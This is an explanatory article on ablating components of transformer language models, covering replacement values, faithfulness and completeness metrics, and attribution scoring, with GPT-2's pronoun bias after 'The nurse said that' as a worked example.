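# Ablating Sets of Components in Language Models: Effects on a Target Behaviour and Side Effects

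## Components, ablation and the quantities measured

In an ablation experiment, researchers override chosen internal parts of a language model as it runs and compare its output with that of the intact model. They use ablation to find the parts a behaviour depends on, and sometimes to remove an unwanted behaviour. Because most behaviours depend on many parts, researchers usually ablate a set of them and observe how the output changes as the set grows. Gendered pronouns are a common test case because both "she" and "he" are grammatical after a phrase such as "The nurse said that", and the balance between them is easy to measure.

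### How a transformer predicts the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It first looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token in the prompt. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, and each layer has two parts. The attention part has several heads that run in parallel, each of which moves information from one token's position to another's. This is how "nurse" can influence a prediction made two words later. The other part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. It contains thousands of neurons, each of which computes a single number from the vector it receives and outputs a fixed vector scaled by that number.

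Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this architecture in the form that most ablation work now takes for granted. Heads and MLPs do not overwrite the vector at a position. They read it and add their own output to it, so the vector is a running sum, known as the residual stream. With r for the stream, a for the attention output and m for the MLP output, layer i computes

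r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

The attention output is itself a sum over heads, and the MLP output a sum over neurons. After the last layer the model multiplies the stream by a final matrix, which yields one raw score, or logit ℓ, for each token t in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

p(t) = exp(ℓ_t) / Σ_u exp(ℓ_u)

An ablation measures a component's direct and indirect effects on the logits together. The final stream is a sum, so the direct effect of deleting one component's term is easy to work out, apart from a rescaling step just before the final matrix. The indirect effect is harder to predict because every later head and MLP takes the altered sum as input and computes something different from it.

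### Kinds of component

The largest components in common use are whole attention heads and whole MLPs. GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model from OpenAI, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so an experimenter chooses among 144 heads.

A component can be as small as a single neuron. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of dividing Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, into components, using subject-verb agreement (preferring "are" to "is" after "The parents") as the behaviour. Using individual neuron activations gave sets about a hundred times smaller than using the coordinates of the MLP's output. With a good ranking method, about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the behaviour. The meaning of "neuron" varies somewhat between papers. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig,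 Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses it for one coordinate of a layer's whole representation, not for a unit inside an MLP.

A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates an internal vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a feature, and ablating a feature means removing its contribution. As Arora and colleagues point out, the approximation leaves an error term that no feature accounts for.

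An edge is the connection between one component's output and one later component's input. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that overriding an edge is more precise than overriding a whole head, because it changes the input to only one later component instead of all of them. An experimenter can prevent one particular head from receiving the information about "nurse" while all the others still receive it.

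The newest unit is a piece of a weight matrix. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) writes each matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, W ≈ Σ u vᵀ, where each piece detects one direction v in its input and writes one direction u to its output. The paper splits the 24 matrices of a small four-layer model into 38,912 such pieces. The model used about 10,000 of them, and an average of 205 at each token position. Most pieces of the query and key matrices, which determine where a head attends, had weight in every head of their layer, and one pair of pieces produced attention to recent tokens across several heads. Ablating whole heads to remove that computation also removes everything else those heads do. On the prompt "The princess lost", ablating a single piece in the last layer changed the top prediction from "her" to "his".

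### Ablating a set

Let M be the model, x a prompt, S the chosen set and a_c the output of component c. In notation close to that of Miller and colleagues, the ablated run is

M_S(x) = M(x | do(a_c = ã_c for every c in S))

The "do" notation means that the experimenter sets the value instead of letting the model compute it. The replacement value ã_c may be zero, an average, a value from another prompt or an optimised constant. The program runs the model and overwrites the output of each component in S as it reaches it. Components outside S compute their outputs from the inputs they then receive. To ablate a rank-one piece, the experimenter subtracts u vᵀ from the matrix. Neither procedure involves retraining the model.

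The formula leaves several choices open, including which token positions to intervene at. Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies of circuits (sets of components that researchers consider responsible for a task) and found that no two made the same combination of choices.

### Three things to measure

An ablation can change the target output, the other outputs on the same prompts, and the model's performance on unrelated text, and no single number measures all three.

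For the target output, the usual measure is the logit difference between two candidate tokens A and B:

ℓ_A − ℓ_B = ln( p(A) / p(B) )

The equality holds because both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, which cancels. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) recommends this measure because it discounts components that raise A and B together. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) adds that most effects are roughly additive in logits, whereas probability depends on logits exponentially, so the same change in a logit can change the probability a lot or a little depending on the starting point. Subtracting 1 from the logit of a word at 22.4% lowers its probability to 9.6%, a drop of nearly 13 points, while the same subtraction lowers a word at 3.1% by less than 2 points. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation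 Patching in Language Models* (2023), the same interventions on GPT-2 XL made one token position look considerably more important by probability than by logit difference.

For the other outputs, researchers compare whole distributions. With P for the intact model's next-token distribution and Q for the ablated model's, the KL divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_t P(t) ln( P(t) / Q(t) )

This measure is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It measures the size of a change but not its direction, so a shift from "she" to "he" and a shift from "she" to "the" can receive the same score. The experimenter has to list the tokens that gained probability to tell the two shifts apart.

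Perplexity covers the unrelated text. Over T tokens of ordinary writing it is

PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σ_t ln p(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1}) )

A model that always spread its probability evenly over k tokens would have perplexity k. The small model of Bushnaq and colleagues had an average loss of 2.71 per token, or a perplexity of about 15. When they kept only the pieces scored as clearly important at each position, the loss rose to 3.02 and the perplexity to about 20. Perplexity can rise much more than this. In *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), removing a single direction tied to yes-or-no answers raised Gemma-2-27B's perplexity to 2.61 times its normal value, even though the intervention skipped the positions with unusually large activations.

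Perplexity depends on the average loss over all tokens, so it may barely rise when an ablation damages only a few predictions. An ablation that adds 2 nats to the loss on one token in a hundred raises perplexity by only about 2%.

### The nurse prompt

Vig and colleagues found that after "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigns about 22.4% to "she" and 3.1% to "he". They measured bias as the ratio of the anti-stereotypical pronoun's probability to the stereotypical one's, here 3.1/22.4 ≈ 0.14, where 1 would mean no preference. "She" is 7.2 times as likely as "he", so the logit difference ("she" minus "he") is ln 7.2 ≈ 1.98. When they changed "nurse" to "man", "she" fell to 2.4% and "he" rose to 31.5%, which raised the ratio to 13.1 and lowered the logit difference to −2.57.

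Neither the ratio nor the logit difference depends on the remaining 74.5% of the probability, which GPT-2 spreads over all other tokens. The table gives three invented outcomes of an ablation to show how much this can matter. Its KL values treat all other tokens as one, so the true values could be higher.

| Outcome | "she" | "he" | All other tokens | Logit difference | KL divergence, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
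| Intact model | 22.4% | 3.1% | 74.5% | 1.98 | 0 |
| Both pronouns halve | 11.2% | 1.55% | 87.25% | 1.98 | 0.06 |
| "she" falls to the level of "he" | 3.1% | 3.1% | 93.8% | 0 | 0.27 |
| The pronouns meet halfway | 12.75% | 12.75% | 74.5% | 0 | 0.08 |

Halving the probabilities of both pronouns leaves the logit difference unchanged. By this measure, the last two outcomes both count as complete removal of the bias, but "he" gained probability in only one of them. In the other, "she" lost 19.3 percentage points, all of which went to words other than "he" and "she".

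Vig and colleagues considered only the two pronouns, reasoning that a wider set of outputs would make the effect on gender bias harder to isolate. They noted, however, that the full distribution might reveal subtler effects, for instance on other words that carry stereotypes.

Adding a third candidate helps only partly. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026), a benchmark of gendered predictions, reports separate figures for the expected word, its opposite and a neutral word such as "they". For Llama-3.1-8B on stereotypical prompts, these are 67.66, 28.90 and 3.43. They add up to 100, apart from rounding, so they must be shares among three tokens rather than probabilities over the whole vocabulary. On training prompts of the same types, the average raw probability of the expected word was between 8% and 55%. An ablation that lowered the probabilities of all three words by the same proportion would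 leave the shares unchanged.

### Stereotypical and factual gender

Veloso and Schütze separate factual gender (woman/she), which is part of what a word means, from stereotypical gender (nurse/she), which rests on social expectation and varies with time and place. Vig and colleagues made a similar distinction using crowdsourced ratings, which scored each profession from −1 to 1 for each kind of gender. For example, "actress" is female by definition and "nurse" is female by stereotype.

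If "she" becomes less likely after "nurse", a debiasing experiment may have succeeded, but the same change after "woman" means the model has got worse at English. An experimenter who tests only prompts of the "nurse" type cannot tell whether the model has lost the stereotype or stopped marking gender properly.

### Necessity, sufficiency and controls

An experimenter can ablate S and leave the rest of the model running, or keep S and ablate the rest. Ablating S tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour; keeping only S tests whether it is sufficient. Arora and colleagues turn the two tests into scores. With m for the average logit difference:

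faithfulness = [m(only S kept) − m(nothing kept)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing kept)]

completeness = [m(S ablated) − m(nothing kept)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing kept)]

An ideal set has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because removing it eliminates the behaviour. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) applies a similar standard to agreement, calling a component necessary if replacing it with its average brings the model's preference for the correct verb close to zero.

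Tests of sufficiency and necessity can disagree. If two heads each supply the right pronoun independently, either is sufficient and neither is necessary, whereas if one head works only on the output of the other, both are necessary and neither is sufficient alone. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) found large sufficient sets in four models, but ablating just the 20 highest-ranked edges brought faithfulness below 0.1 in every one, so disrupting a computation seems to take fewer components than performing it.

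A sufficient set of components may also produce the output in a different way from the intact model. Bushnaq and colleagues found that six weight pieces were enough to predict "her" after "The princess lost", with a probability of 0.895 against 0.586 in the intact model. Keeping only those six had also removed the pieces that favour other words. A more demanding search retained 150 pieces. When the researchers partly restored the pieces removed from the six-piece model, in a combination chosen to do the most harm, its probability for "her" fell below 0.0005.

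Overriding any fifty neurons disturbs a model to some extent, so a fall in "she" might reflect general disturbance. Both tests therefore need a comparison, and the standard one is a random control, an equally large set of randomly chosen components. Veloso and Schütze found that zeroing the 50 top-ranked neurons in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the expected word's share by more than 20 points, while zeroing 50 random neurons changed it only from 67.66 to 67.68. A random control is more convincing if its neurons match the chosen ones in layer and typical activation, since zeroing a neuron that is nearly inactive on the prompt has little effect.

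Sufficiency also needs a baseline. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) counts the predictions that stay the same when only the token's own embedding is kept at the final position. These predictions are not evidence that any set is sufficient. A random control also does not show whether the chosen components matter specifically to the target behaviour or to the model's behaviour in general. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) therefore reports a specificity gap alongside necessity, comparing the damage to the target task with the damage to other tasks. For sets found with one attribution method, the gap was only 5 to 7 points.

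### Two meanings of "dose"

Researchers describe two quantities as doses. One is set size, N, the number of components they ablate together. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, plots KL divergence against the number of features in the ablated group.

The other is ablation strength, λ, which Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, define with a pair of prompts, x and x′, that differ only in the attribute under study. If a component's activation is a(x) on one and a(x′) on the other, with midpoint m, then

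a(λ) = m + (λ/2) · (a(x) − a(x′))

Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the "nurse" prompt and 2 on the "man" prompt. Then λ = +1 leaves it at 6, λ = 0 sets it to 4, where it no longer distinguishes the prompts, and λ = −1 sets it to 2. Setting it to zero would correspond to λ = −2, well past its value on the "man" prompt.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) varies strength in a simpler way, by scaling the outputs of a fixed group of heads in GPT-2 small down to zero in four equal steps. The task was to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the right name. The logit margin for that name fell from 2.58 to 2.36, by a little less at each step, while N stayed the same.

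A curve against N cannot replace a curve against λ, because changing N changes the set of components and changing λ does not. Going from 10 components to 20 adds ten that normally ranked lower, so the curve's shape depends on the ranking as well as on the model. The curve against N may therefore flatten simply because the added components are irrelevant. If the curve against λ flattens, the cause must be how the rest of the model responds to the same components.

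## What value replaces a removed component

The result of an ablation depends on the value that replaces the component's output. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on "The nurse said that", 1 on "The man said that" and 2 on average over a large set of prompts. To find out what the neuron contributes to the prediction of "she" after the first prompt, an experimenter could replace the 4 with 0, 1, 2 or another number, and each choice gives the later layers a different input.

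Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement value can damage a model's predictions. Deletion removes information about the prompt that the component passed to later layers. Spoofing gives those layers false information, so they may process the prompt as if it were a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training and produce incoherent output. Only the damage from deletion reflects what the component contributes, but a rise in loss could come from either.

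### Zero, mean, resampled and swapped values

A component's output on a prompt x is a(x) = μ + δ(x), where μ is its average output over a reference set of prompts and δ(x) is the part specific to x. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses this decomposition to compare the two most common ablation methods. Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only δ(x).

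Zero ablation is convenient because it needs no reference set, but zero is an arbitrary value for most components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* acknowledges this, though its main experiments use zero ablation. If the example neuron's activation hardly ever falls below 1, the later layers have adapted to an input that almost always contains some of the neuron's output vector. Zeroing the neuron removes this constant contribution as well as the part that varies between inputs.

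Miller and colleagues show that the choice of replacement value can change whether a connection counts as part of a circuit. Their example is a toy transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. The connection counts as part of the circuit when it is tested by zeroing, which destroys the positional information, but not when its value is copied from another prompt, which changes nothing.

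Zero would be a neutral value in a model trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, because the later layers would have adapted to missing inputs. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* discusses this idea in an appendix, but notes that dropout also encourages a model to spread each computation over many components, which makes it harder to find the ones responsible for a behaviour.

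Mean ablation removes only what varies across the reference set, so its effect depends on which prompts are in the set. If they all mention female-stereotyped jobs, the mean retains whatever they have in common, including the information that favours "she". An experimenter might then wrongly conclude that the component has nothing to do with gender. The mean may also be a value that the component never takes. For example, a neuron whose activation is 4 half the time and 1 the other half has a mean of 2.5.

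Resample ablation replaces the component's output with its output on another prompt, chosen at random. The new value is one the component actually produces, but it carries information about the other prompt. If that prompt is about an actress, the new value may support "she" as strongly as the original did.

Miller and colleagues found a clear case of replacement values adding foreign information in a task where the model Pythia 2.8B names a famous athlete's sport. When they mean-ablated the whole model, accuracy was roughly 33%, the rate expected from guessing among the three possible sports. When they instead copied in values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy was 0% because the model named the other athlete's sport.

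A counterfactual swap takes the value from a prompt that differs from the original only in the attribute under study, like the nurse and man prompts of Vig and colleagues. Because the two prompts share most of their words, the swapped value conflicts less with the rest of the computation. The swap still injects a signal, but a known one. The example neuron drops from 4 to 1 and now supports "he" as much as it would after "man". A swap therefore measures the effect of reversing the information, which can be up to twice the effect of removing it.

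Li and Janson raise two objections to swaps. First, swaps require matched prompts, which are easy to construct for pronouns but may be impossible to construct for more general behaviours. Second, the replacement value still depends on the original prompt and can contain useful information about it, so they class the swap as a partial ablation. Zero, mean and resample ablation are total ablations, meaning that the replacement value is statistically independent of the prompt.

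### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson's own method uses the constant that does the least damage. For a component c and a distribution D of prompts, the replacement value is

a* = arg min_a E_{x∼D} L( M(x | do(a_c = a)), M(x) )

Here L is the KL divergence between the ablated model's predictions and the intact model's. The constant is the same for every prompt, so it contains no information about any particular prompt. No formula gives a*, so in practice the search for it starts from the component's mean and uses gradient descent.

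Replacing a component with the optimal constant gives the lowest loss that any total ablation can achieve. If a method draws its replacement value at random, independently of the prompt, its expected loss is the average of the losses from the constants it might draw, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Li and Janson infer that any loss above this minimum must be due to spoofing, since the optimal constant gives the later layers no more information about the prompt than the other value did.

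Optimal ablation was tested on GPT-2 small with the name-completion task, ablating one attention head or MLP at a time. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss under resampling and 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation. By the paper's reasoning, nearly nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component was spoofing. Optimal ablation also ranked components in much the same order as the counterfactual swap, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with about 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling, and 0.590 for zero ablation.

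Optimal constants still give lower loss than the other replacements when many components are ablated together. When everything outside circuits of 1,000 edges was ablated, loss with optimal constants was 32% lower than with swaps, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampled values.

Optimal ablation is designed to minimise loss, so these figures alone do not show that it is the more accurate measure. Its agreement with swaps is better evidence, as is a comparison with the circuit that researchers had earlier worked out by hand for the same task. Under the older methods, automated search found circuits with fewer edges and 84–85% lower loss than the handmade circuit, which would mean that the researchers had missed most of what mattered. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss.

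The method has limits, some of which Li and Janson state. If a component always carries strong and exact information, no constant is neutral. The optimised constants may also activate a mechanism that the intact model does not use for the task. The best constant for one component depends on which others are missing, so an experimenter who wants a curve over many set sizes has to optimise the constants again for each set.

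Optimising the constant can also fail to remove a bias, for a reason similar to the problem with means. The objective favours constants that preserve the model's original predictions, so if every prompt in D is of the "nurse" type, the best constant may be one that supports "she". The ablation would then leave the bias in place.

### Putting every method on one axis

Ahmad and colleagues point out that each of these methods amounts to a choice of ablation strength, although the experimenter rarely knows which. With m again for the midpoint between the component's activations on a prompt x and its partner x′, and Δ = a(x′) − a(x) for the contrast between them, setting the component to a value v is an ablation of strength

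λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

For the example neuron on the "nurse" prompt, a(x) = 4 and a(x′) = 1, so m = 2.5 and Δ = −3. Setting the neuron to zero gives λ = 2(2.5 − 0)/(−3) ≈ −1.67, which is past full inversion (λ = −1). Setting it to the dataset mean of 2 gives λ = 2(2.5 − 2)/(−3) ≈ −0.33, a mild inversion. On the "man" prompt, the two activations swap and Δ becomes +3.

| Value given to the neuron | λ on the "nurse" prompt | λ on the "man" prompt |
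|---|---|---|
| Its own (4 or 1) | +1 | +1 |
| Zero | −1.67 | +1.67 |
| Dataset mean (2) | −0.33 | +0.33 |
| Midpoint (2.5) | 0 | 0 |
| The partner's (1 or 4) | −1 | −1 |

On the "man" prompt, zeroing the neuron strengthens the existing signal. Setting the neuron to any constant removes the difference in its value between the two prompts, but unless the constant is the midpoint of the original values, it also shifts both prompts to the same side. An experimenter who tests only "nurse" prompts could mistake this shift for a reversal. Ahmad and colleagues show that, if later components respond linearly, no constant can reverse a difference between two classes of prompt. Reversal requires a separate value for each class, as in a swap.

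The strength also varies from pair to pair. Suppose the same neuron is at 2.6 and 2.4 on another pair of prompts. The midpoint is still 2.5, but the contrast is only 0.2, so the dataset mean has a strength of −5. Ahmad and colleagues mean-ablated real neurons and found strengths of up to 5.1 in either direction. Resampling from a pool with equal numbers of both classes was close to a coin flip between +1, which changes nothing, and −1, which is a full swap.

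Mean ablation does better on average. If a fraction q of the reference set belongs to the same class as the prompt, the average strength of the gender signal across the set is 2q − 1, which is 0 for a balanced set. If the reference set contains only "nurse" prompts, q is 1 and the average strength is +1, so on average the ablation removes none of the signal.

The strength of an ablation also varies between components. A second neuron with activations of 1 and −1 has its midpoint at 0, so zeroing it removes the signal exactly. An experimenter who zeroes both neurons neutralises the second neuron's signal and more than inverts the first's, but would report both as the same ablation. A curve plotted against set size has this problem throughout, because the ablation's strength differs for each added component and each prompt.

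Ahmad and colleagues tested their approach mainly on true-or-false judgements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, where one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the correct answer. The conversion from v to λ is arithmetic and applies to any matched pair. They also report that later components respond almost in proportion to λ. Their account of self-repair relies on this affine law, but they confirmed it only for λ between −1 and +1, and zeroing the example neuron falls outside that range.

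A strength inside the range can still produce an abnormal internal state. Li and Janson observe that the other neurons in a neuron's layer usually almost determine its value, so overriding it produces a combination that the model practically never encounters, even if the new value is ordinary by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention often moved internal representations away from their natural distribution. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed that estimates from copied activations contain interaction effects that grow with the distance between the original and the replacement. This is a reason to prefer replacements close to the original when possible.

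### The six choices of Miller and colleagues

The replacement value is one of six choices that, according to Miller and colleagues, a researcher must state before anyone can interpret an ablation:

- the granularity of the parts, such as whole layers, heads or neurons
- whether to override a part's whole output, a single edge, or an entire path from input to output
- the replacement value
- the token positions at which to intervene
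- the direction, which means either destroying the signal in a normal run or restoring it in a run on an altered prompt
- whether to override the circuit itself or everything outside it

To see how much these choices matter, Miller and colleagues re-tested a published circuit for the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. Its discoverers had mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, treating token positions separately, and found that the circuit recovered 87% of the intact model's logit difference. Ablating edges instead of heads raised the score. With separate token positions, the median was well over 100%, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for heads. Ablating at all token positions also lowered the score.

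Seemingly minor details also affected the score. It rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the means. It was higher for sentences that named the two people in one order than in the other. It was also higher when the researchers calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged, instead of averaging the logit differences first. Scores for single prompts varied enormously, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores that large can arise when the divisor, the intact model's logit difference, is close to zero.

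Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly defines the task. Zero ablation tests for everything GPT-2 needs to complete the sentence with the right name, including whatever determines that a name should come next. Mean ablation over similar sentences leaves that part intact and tests only how the model chooses between names. Likewise, after "The nurse said that", zeroing a component may remove both the information that a pronoun is likely and information about gender, and "she" could then lose probability to words such as "the". Replacing the component's output with an average over matched "nurse" and "man" prompts keeps the information that a pronoun is likely.

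### Zero and mean ablation compared

Several studies have applied both zero and mean ablation to the same components, and in some the choice made little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, and general performance fell by 1.0 point with either. *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that the first MLP of GPT-2 small ranked highest among groups of components for factual recall under zero, mean and swap ablation, although the size of the effects depended on the method.

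Similar results from two replacement values are less informative when the values are nearly equal. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) ablated the 1% of residual-stream coordinates that responded most to each of 67 grammatical phenomena. In five of seven models, the damage from replacing these coordinates with zeros and with means correlated at 0.988 or higher. But the "mean" was a single number pooled over all coordinates in all layers, and its absolute value in those five models was at most 0.001, so the two ablations were nearly identical. In GPT-2 XL, where the pooled mean was often clearly different from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

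In their experiments, zeroing the selected coordinates lowered accuracy by 7.61 points on average, while zeroing random ones lowered it by 1.68. Replacing coordinates with their means lowered accuracy by 7.88 points for the selected coordinates and 5.82 for random ones. The selected coordinates looked about equally important under both methods, but under mean ablation random coordinates produced most of that drop too. A random control therefore has to use the same replacement value as the main experiment.

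*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for weights in a small Gemma model. Replacing weights with their overall mean, which is close to zero, had almost the same effect as replacing them with zero. Replacing them with row or column means made the generated text more variable.

The largest disagreement between zero and mean ablation is in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026). A reward model scores responses by how well they match human preferences, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. Tanwar and Atanasova trained reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, starting from six small language models. They ablated the neurons with the highest average activation, normally the top 10%, and then measured accuracy, which is how often a model gives the higher score to the response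 that people preferred. Across the 18 combinations of model and training objective, accuracy ranged from 48% to 68% after zero ablation and from 7% to 79% after mean ablation. The reported spread within a combination was also larger for mean ablation in 17 of the 18. They used zero ablation for the rest of their work.

This result may not carry over to other experiments. The neurons were selected for high average activation, so their means were far from zero, and mean ablation held a large group of them at high values at once. For neurons that average close to zero, the two methods would be nearly the same. The models were also small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and produced a single score instead of a distribution over words. Stability also doesn't make zero ablation the better measure. A model that can only guess has a stable accuracy whatever damaged it, and half of the accuracies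 after zeroing were within 3 points of the 50% expected from guessing.

*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting Llama models to low-resource languages, found instead that faithfulness varied more when ablated attention heads were replaced with zeros than with means. In the 3-billion-parameter model, one set of heads retained 69.9% of the intact model's accuracy when everything else was zeroed, yet zeroing that set lowered accuracy by only 5.6%. The paper suggests that such a high score can come from redundancy or from removing other heads that had been interfering.

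Mean ablation may change the model too little to be useful. In preliminary experiments for *Thinking Sparks!*, the versions of mean ablation that were practical to run often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The study therefore replaced the heads' outputs with zeros, and it treats a large drop only as evidence that the model needs those heads in some way, which could include needing a constant they supply.

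## Ranking components one at a time

Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers), so an experimenter who wants to ablate 50 of them needs a way to choose. The usual method is to give every component an attribution score and ablate the N components with the highest scores. The scores are only estimates, so careful experimenters test the selected set on prompts that were not used in the ranking. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a model compares numbers, ranks neurons on one set of examples, tests the top ones on another set and compares them with two random sets of the same number of neurons. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* ranks neurons on 400 pairs of sentences and tests them on 192 other pairs.

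### The indirect effect

The most direct way to score a component is to change it alone and measure the change in the output. Vig and colleagues did this with causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for separating the routes by which a cause produces its effect. In a standard example, a drug affects patients' health directly and also indirectly, because its side effects lead them to take aspirin, which affects their health too. In a language model, a changed word in the prompt corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or attention head to the aspirin.

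Let y be the bias ratio from the nurse example, p(he)/p(she). The total effect of changing "nurse" to "man" is the proportional change in this ratio:

TE = y(man prompt) / y(nurse prompt) − 1 = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

To find how much of this effect passes through one neuron, the experimenter

1. runs the model on "The man said that" and records the neuron's value at the word "man"
2. runs the model on "The nurse said that", but gives the neuron the recorded value at the word "nurse"
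3. compares the new ratio with the original one.

The indirect effect is

NIE = y(nurse prompt, neuron from man prompt) / y(nurse prompt) − 1

If the ratio rises from 0.14 to 0.21, for example, the neuron's indirect effect is 0.5. Vig and colleagues measured the direct effect the opposite way, by changing the prompt to "man" and keeping the neuron at its "nurse" value. For professions with a male stereotype, such as "doctor", they used "woman" instead of "man". They averaged these effects over 2,873 prompts, made from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions.

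Vig and colleagues made counterfactual swaps of one component at a time. The neurons with the largest effects were in the word embeddings and the first layer. For attention heads, the researchers used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which can continue with "was caring" (the nurse) or "was screaming" (the farmer), and changed "she" to "he". A few heads in the middle layers had by far the largest effects, and many other heads had effects in the opposite direction. The researchers then swapped the top-ranked components together, in groups of increasing size.

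The indirect effect is an actual measurement that includes how later layers respond to the change, but it requires one run of the model per component per prompt. That is practical for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but scoring every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B on 2,873 prompts would take about 1.3 billion runs.

Using a ratio also distorts the scores. A neuron that doubles y has an effect of +1 and a neuron that halves it has an effect of −0.5, although both shift the logit difference by the same amount in opposite directions. A prompt on which y starts close to zero can show a very large proportional change and dominate the average. Measuring the change in the logit difference would avoid both problems, although Vig and colleagues report that their findings held under several other measures. Any method that tests components one at a time also gives low scores to redundant heads, each of which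 can supply the right pronoun alone.

### Gradient times activation

Derivatives make it possible to estimate all the effects at once. A backward pass, the computation that models use in training, yields the derivative of one chosen output with respect to every activation in the model. With m for that output, here the logit difference between "she" and "he", attribution patching scores component c as

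score(c) = (a_c(x′) − a_c(x)) · ∂m/∂a_c

where x is the original prompt and x′ its partner, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* sets out. Take the neuron whose activation is 4 on the "nurse" prompt and 1 on the "man" prompt, and suppose that each extra unit of activation adds 0.2 to the logit difference. Its score is (1 − 4) × 0.2 = −0.6, which means that the swap should lower the logit difference by about 0.6. Two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt are enough to score every neuron in the model.

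*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses subject-verb agreement to explain the two factors. A neuron that is strongly active for "keys" and weakly active for "key" has a large activation difference, but it scores highly only if the model's choice of verb is also sensitive to its activation.

A related score, gradient times activation, needs no second prompt:

score(c) = a_c · ∂m/∂a_c

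Gradient times activation is the same kind of estimate with zero as the replacement value. For the example neuron it is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, so zeroing the neuron should lower the logit difference by 0.8. The two scores can rank neurons very differently. A neuron whose activation is 5 on both prompts scores zero by attribution patching, because swapping its value would change nothing, but it may score highly by gradient times activation. An experimenter who plans to swap values should therefore not rank neurons by the estimated effect of zeroing them.

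These estimates match real interventions better in some models than in others. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two in models that control robots, using whole layers as components. In GR00T N1.7, the estimated and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.972. In π0.5, the estimates were reasonably close in early layers but increasingly underestimated the effects in later ones.

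The estimates fail when the output does not change linearly with a neuron's activation. Suppose the probability of "she" rises from 0 to 0.3 as the activation goes from 0 to 3, and then stays at 0.3. At an activation of 4, the gradient is zero, so both scores are zero, even though zeroing the neuron would reduce the probability from 0.3 to 0.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deal with this problem by averaging the gradient over a path instead of taking it at one point. Veloso and Schütze used the method to find gender neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B. For a neuron with activation a, the score is

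IG = a · (1/m) · Σ ∂P/∂a, evaluated at a·k/m for k = 1, …, m

where P is the probability of the expected word and m is now the number of steps, in their case 20. In the example above, the slope is 0.1 over the first three quarters of the path from 0 to 4 and zero over the rest, so the average gradient is 0.075 and the score is 4 × 0.075 = 0.3. This is exactly the probability that zeroing the neuron would remove.

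The two match because the integral of a derivative along a path is the difference between the values at its two ends. For one neuron moved alone, the score therefore approximates the effect of zeroing that neuron, which an experimenter could measure with one extra run instead of 20 gradient computations. The method saves computation only when many components share one path. Veloso and Schütze scored edges using a five-step path between the token embeddings of two prompts, which lets every edge share the same few backward passes.

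*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* instead handles curvature with relevance patching, which treats each nonlinear function as a fixed multiplier during the backward pass. This makes the gradient less noisy and requires no path.

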